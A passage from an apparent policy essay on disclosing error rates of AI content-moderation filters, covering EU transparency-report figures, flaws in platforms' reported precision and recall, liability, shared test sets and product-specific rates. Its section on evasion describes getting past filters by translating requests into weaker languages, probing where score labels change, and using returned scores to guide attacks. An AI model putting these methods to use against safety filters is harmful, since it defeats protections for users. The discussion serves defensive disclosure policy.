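| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
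| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The platforms seem to have measured accuracy on very different material. Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary posts, whereas TikTok's are consistent with a sample of almost entirely harmful ones, perhaps items its systems had already flagged. Facebook's recall of 52% doesn't show that its filters are worse than TikTok's, which had a recall of 93.8%, because finding harmful posts among all posts is much harder than confirming them among flagged ones.

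The precision, recall and accuracy that Snapchat reported can't all describe the same set of items. A filter with that precision and recall would have at least 88% accuracy on any set of items, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged the results of several classifiers, which can produce such a mismatch.

Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its filters missed 99.85% of harmful user content but were 98.9% accurate. Filters that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy to one decimal place. YouTube may have defined recall in an unusual way, since its reported recall for ads is nearly perfect.

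Comparing languages is even harder. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country rather than by language, and that Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn, stating in one place that it gave figures for 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

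The European Commission said in March 2026 that the template made it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Even these counts are unreliable. Platforms also have to record each decision in a public EU database, and the two sources should roughly agree. But LinkedIn reported 4.01 million decisions taken on its own initiative under its own rules and recorded about 150,000 in the database. YouTube reported nearly 30 million such decisions, excluding ads, and recorded about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right.

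A template for AI filters could avoid some of these problems by having providers report counts of each kind of error and describe how they chose the test items. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before publication. Such a check could reject impossible combinations like Snapchat's, but it couldn't show whether the sample was fair.

### Would disclosure help people evade the filter?

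Attackers could use a table of miss rates to find a filter's weak points. A reader of the specimen would learn that the filter misses more self-harm content in Portuguese than in English, and might translate a request into Portuguese before sending it. Publishing false positive rates is much less risky, because knowing how often a filter blocks harmless questions doesn't help anyone disguise a harmful one.

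Attackers can also learn this by sending the same request in several languages and seeing which version gets through. Several providers already return scores for individual messages, which are more useful to attackers than error rates. Kisielewicz and colleagues used one model's scores to guide the attacks that got past it.

Keeping cut-offs secret gives little protection when a filter returns both scores and labels. An attacker with an account could send varied messages and note where "low" becomes "medium". In Google's published samples, the severity label changes somewhere between 0.28 and 0.31. Google's guide says that Google rounds the scores to one decimal place, but the scores in the samples have eight.

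The risk is greater for jailbreaks and other deliberate attacks, where a detailed breakdown could show attackers a weakness before the provider fixes it. A provider could give those results only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement, and publish them once it has a fix. It would have to vet the customers, because attackers can open accounts. While results are confidential, outside researchers can't check them, and an operator can't use them to compare filters before it signs a contract. Confidentiality is therefore reasonable for results on attacks, but a poor choice for results on homework questions that the filter wrongly blocks.

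### Do published figures become promises?

A company's lawyers might reasonably worry that a customer will sue if a filter with a published miss rate of 10% misses 15%. The EU's rules for independent audits of very large platforms define a "misstatement" to include unintentional errors in reported data, so an honest mistake could count against a platform. Those rules don't cover companies merely because they sell filters, but a customer could make a similar complaint under a contract.

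A provider can reduce the risk by separating what it measured from what it guarantees. The statement "We measured 0.2% on this sample in August 2026" stays true even if a customer later sees 0.4%. A guarantee covers future messages, and the provider can charge for it, limit it to certain traffic and specify the compensation. Cloud companies already guarantee that a service will be available for a certain share of each month, and they refund part of the fee if it isn't.

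In the EU, the instructions for a high-risk system must state the accuracy that customers can expect. As well as publishing a measurement, the provider would have to explain why it expects the test result to hold, and under what conditions.

A provider that publishes nothing leaves the risk of mistakes with the operator, who usually knows less about the filter. A small company that builds a tutor can't easily test 20,000 messages in each language before launch, but the provider can spread the cost of testing over all its customers.

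### Who chooses the test set?

A provider that publishes its own results can choose a test on which its filter does well. AWS reports over 78% recall for its Standard tier, which means the filter missed less than 22% of harmful content. In Kang and colleagues' YouTube test, Amazon's filter missed between 24% and 83%, depending on the category. The two tests may have covered different tiers and different content, so both results could be correct. But an operator who saw only AWS's figure would underestimate how much the filter could miss on material like YouTube's.

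Results would be easier to compare if several providers ran their filters on the same test set, with an independent organization choosing the items and keeping the labels. A fully public set would be easier for others to check, but providers could train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their scores would then overstate how well the filters do on new messages. The organization could instead publish a sample, keep the rest private and replace some items each year.

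A shared set needs shared definitions too. Microsoft counts a neutral reference to genocide as medium-severity violence, but another company might count it as harmless. The organization could label each item under several definitions and report results for each. Operators could then use the results for the definition closest to their own policy.

Even with a good shared set, the provider still has to measure wrong blocks on ordinary traffic, as in the specimen.

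### Do error rates carry over to another product?

An average from a provider's traffic may be a poor guide to a product with unusual users. In the specimen, the middle setting wrongly blocks 0.2% of ordinary English messages for violence but 10% of violent fiction. If violent fiction made up a fifth of the harmless messages on the crime-fiction tool, the filter would wrongly block about

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 2.2%

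of them, eleven times the rate for ordinary messages. At the most lenient setting, the figure would be about 0.6%.

A provider can answer this objection by publishing separate rates for several kinds of traffic, which operators can then combine in the proportions they expect. For a violence filter, good choices would be fiction, medicine, history and news. The result would still be an estimate, because one company's crime fiction may be more violent than another's, but it would be much closer to the operator's actual rate than the overall average is. The same method works for misses if the operator knows roughly which kinds of harmful messages it receives, but few operators know this before launch.

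A provider could also privately give each operator figures for that operator's product. The provider already knows what share of the operator's messages each setting would block, and it could show how that compares with similar products. If the filter on one AI tutor blocked 3% of messages and the filters on most other tutors blocked 0.5%, the operator would know to check what its filter was blocking. Without labels, the provider couldn't say how many of those blocks were wrong, but the operator could estimate this by reading a few hundred of them.

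Published rates would still be useful after the operator had measured its own. If the false positive rate on the operator's product later doubles but the provider's figure for the same version of the filter stays at 0.2%, the product's messages have probably changed.
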